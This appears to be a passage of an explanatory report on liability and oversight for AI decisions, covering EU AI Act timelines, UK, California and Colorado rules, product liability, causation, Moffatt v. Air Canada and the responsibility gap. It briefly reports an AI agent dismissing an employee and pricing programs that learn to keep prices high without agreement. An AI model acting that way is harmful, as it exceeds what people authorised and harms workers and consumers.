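The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally doesn't require them to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained in AI suggested that awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it.

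The Act classifies systems by their use.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Pricing life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification, such as DERM and ChestLink | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | – |
| Ordering stock and setting ordinary shop prices | No | – |
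| Hiring, dismissing or monitoring shop staff | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Most of a retailer's programs are therefore outside the EU's high-risk rules, but the rules would probably apply to an AI agent that dismissed an employee in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force a week earlier and postponed them. The new date is December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, according to National Law Review, and August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. The delay may last longer for some programs, because a system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only after a significant change to its design.

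Companies also lack some of the guidance they need. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) lists other guidelines that are still to come, including guidelines on risk management.

### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions, but it must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions mostly remain for decisions that use health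 data, so the change helps lenders more than clinics.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover programs that replace or substantially replace a human decision on matters such as loans, jobs and health care. To stay outside the rules, a business needs a person who understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal bank and medical privacy laws, so the rules do not apply to many loans and treatments.

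The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies more broadly. It covers programs that "materially influence" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking an applicant, even if a person then decides. It replaces a stricter 2024 law and takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

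| | What triggers the right | Must a person reconsider the case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A significant decision made solely by automated means, including a score that another company draws strongly on | Yes, on request |
| UK | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on request |
| California | A significant decision in which a program replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | Usually, if the business offers an appeal instead of letting people opt out of the program |
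| Colorado | An adverse decision that a program materially influenced | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The first three sets of rules usually would not apply to a lender whose loan officer reads every file, looks at the program's forecast and decides for herself. In Colorado, the applicant would still have rights if the forecast affected the result.

Colorado also has the most detailed definition of a proper review. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the primary evidence, and must have the authority to overrule the program and not simply default to its output. An insurer's doctor who signed denials without opening the files would not meet these requirements.

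But the words "commercially reasonable" could make the right much weaker. A lender may argue that a £40 review is unreasonable for a £100 loan, and the state's attorney general has yet to settle such questions in detailed rules. The law also exempts FDA-regulated medical devices, fraud prevention and most work by health-care organisations covered by federal medical-privacy law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so a refused borrower can't sue a lender just for denying her a review.

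### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

Suppose a European clinic buys an eye-testing program in 2027. The clinic later replaces its camera with a model that the program's instructions don't list, and doesn't test the two together. A doctor supervises the program but sees only the patients it flags. The program clears a man who has retinopathy, and he loses much of the sight in one eye before his next test.

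A patient injured because a program missed their condition could claim against the developer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to show that the program was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that the developer was careless. However, one missed case doesn't prove a defect in a program whose developer says it finds 87% of cases. The patient would have a better claim if the program accepted images from unsuitable cameras without a warning, or if an update from the developer had made it worse.

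His claim against the clinic would usually be for negligence. The details vary by country, but he would generally have to show that the clinic owed him reasonable care, failed to provide it and so caused his injury. The untested camera is good evidence of such a failure. A clinic is also normally responsible for its employees' mistakes at work.

The doctor's liability depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done in her position. She never saw the man's photographs, so a court would probably not blame her for misreading them. If she knew about the new camera and ignored it, she might share the blame.

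A liability insurer pays if the clinic is liable and the policy covers the claim, and may then try to recover some of the money from the developer. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes claims arising from generative AI. A small company that relies on a chatbot could be left unable to pay such a claim.

Contracts can divide the cost between the developer and the clinic, but under the directive they can't remove the patient's claim. In discrimination cases, Colorado courts must divide liability between the developer and the organisation using the program according to each one's fault, and a contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

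A wrongly refused borrower has fewer options. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not the cost of a more expensive loan. She could sue for discrimination, or claim compensation under the GDPR if the lender broke Article 22 and this caused her loss. If the lender followed the rules but its forecast was wrong, she probably can't claim anything.

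### Proving what caused the harm

The man at the clinic may lose his case even if he knows whom to sue. With the old camera, the program missed 13 of every 100 patients with the disease. If the new camera lowers the program's sensitivity to 78%, it misses 22, nine more because of the change. Nobody knows which nine, so each of the 22 patients has a 41% chance (9/22) of being one of them. A civil court typically requires a probability of more than 50% that the change caused the harm.

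| Sensitivity with the new camera | Missed per 100 | Missed because of the camera | Chance for each missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 78% | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| 70% | 30 | 17 | 57% |

If a court relied only on these figures, all 22 claims in the second row would fail, even though the clinic had harmed nine of the people. All 30 claims in the third row could succeed, including those of 13 people whose disease the program would have missed anyway. Evidence about the man's own photographs, such as a blur typical of the new camera, would be much more useful to him than the overall rates.

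He would also have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved his sight. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English case that involved no program, a doctor negligently told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless. The delay reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. Although it was clear who had made the mistake, the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the man's claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

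The Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. These rules apply to claims against the developer but not to ordinary negligence claims against the clinic. In 2022 the Commission proposed similar rules for negligence claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

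### The Air Canada chatbot

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused the discount, he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

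The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the award was small. Moffatt's case was also unusually easy to prove, because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to compare with the written policy. A patient whose scan a program has misread doesn't have such clear evidence.

### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The makers and users of a learning machine can't fully predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them, and the machine can't take the blame.

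Developers and clinics can be responsible for their choices about a program without foreseeing any particular error. Unpredictability is a stronger argument against responsibility for a single surprising error than for those choices. The developers of an eye-testing program can measure that it misses about 13 in 100 cases, even though they can't foresee which ones. A clinic can then decide whether that rate is acceptable, how to supervise the program and when to stop using it. An employer similarly can't predict every mistake an employee will make, but is usually liable for those made at work.

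Legal liability doesn't always require blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care. Utah's waivers for AI prescribing still leave patients free to sue. People or companies can therefore still be liable for what an autonomous program does.

However, there are real gaps in liability. Even if the clinic had used the right camera, the developer had tested the program properly and the doctor had supervised it well, the man could still have been one of the 13 whose disease the program misses, and probably nobody would owe him compensation. The same is true when a careful eye doctor misses a case, so autonomy didn't create this gap. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement may create a newer kind of gap, because competition law mainly prohibits agreements.

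If nobody is liable, lawmakers have to create a new obligation, such as a fund that compensates every patient whose disease a program misses. The clinic could pay into the fund for each test. If the average payment were £50,000 and one test in 10,000 led to serious harm, the contribution would be £5 per test, plus administrative costs.

A harmed person may need access to records to prove that somebody is liable. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. A patient who has yearly eye tests might not learn that a program missed his disease until a year later, when the clinic may have deleted the log showing which camera and version of the program it used. Colorado sets a three-year minimum for keeping the records that organisations need to show compliance, but its exemptions for medicine mean this rule usually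 wouldn't help him.
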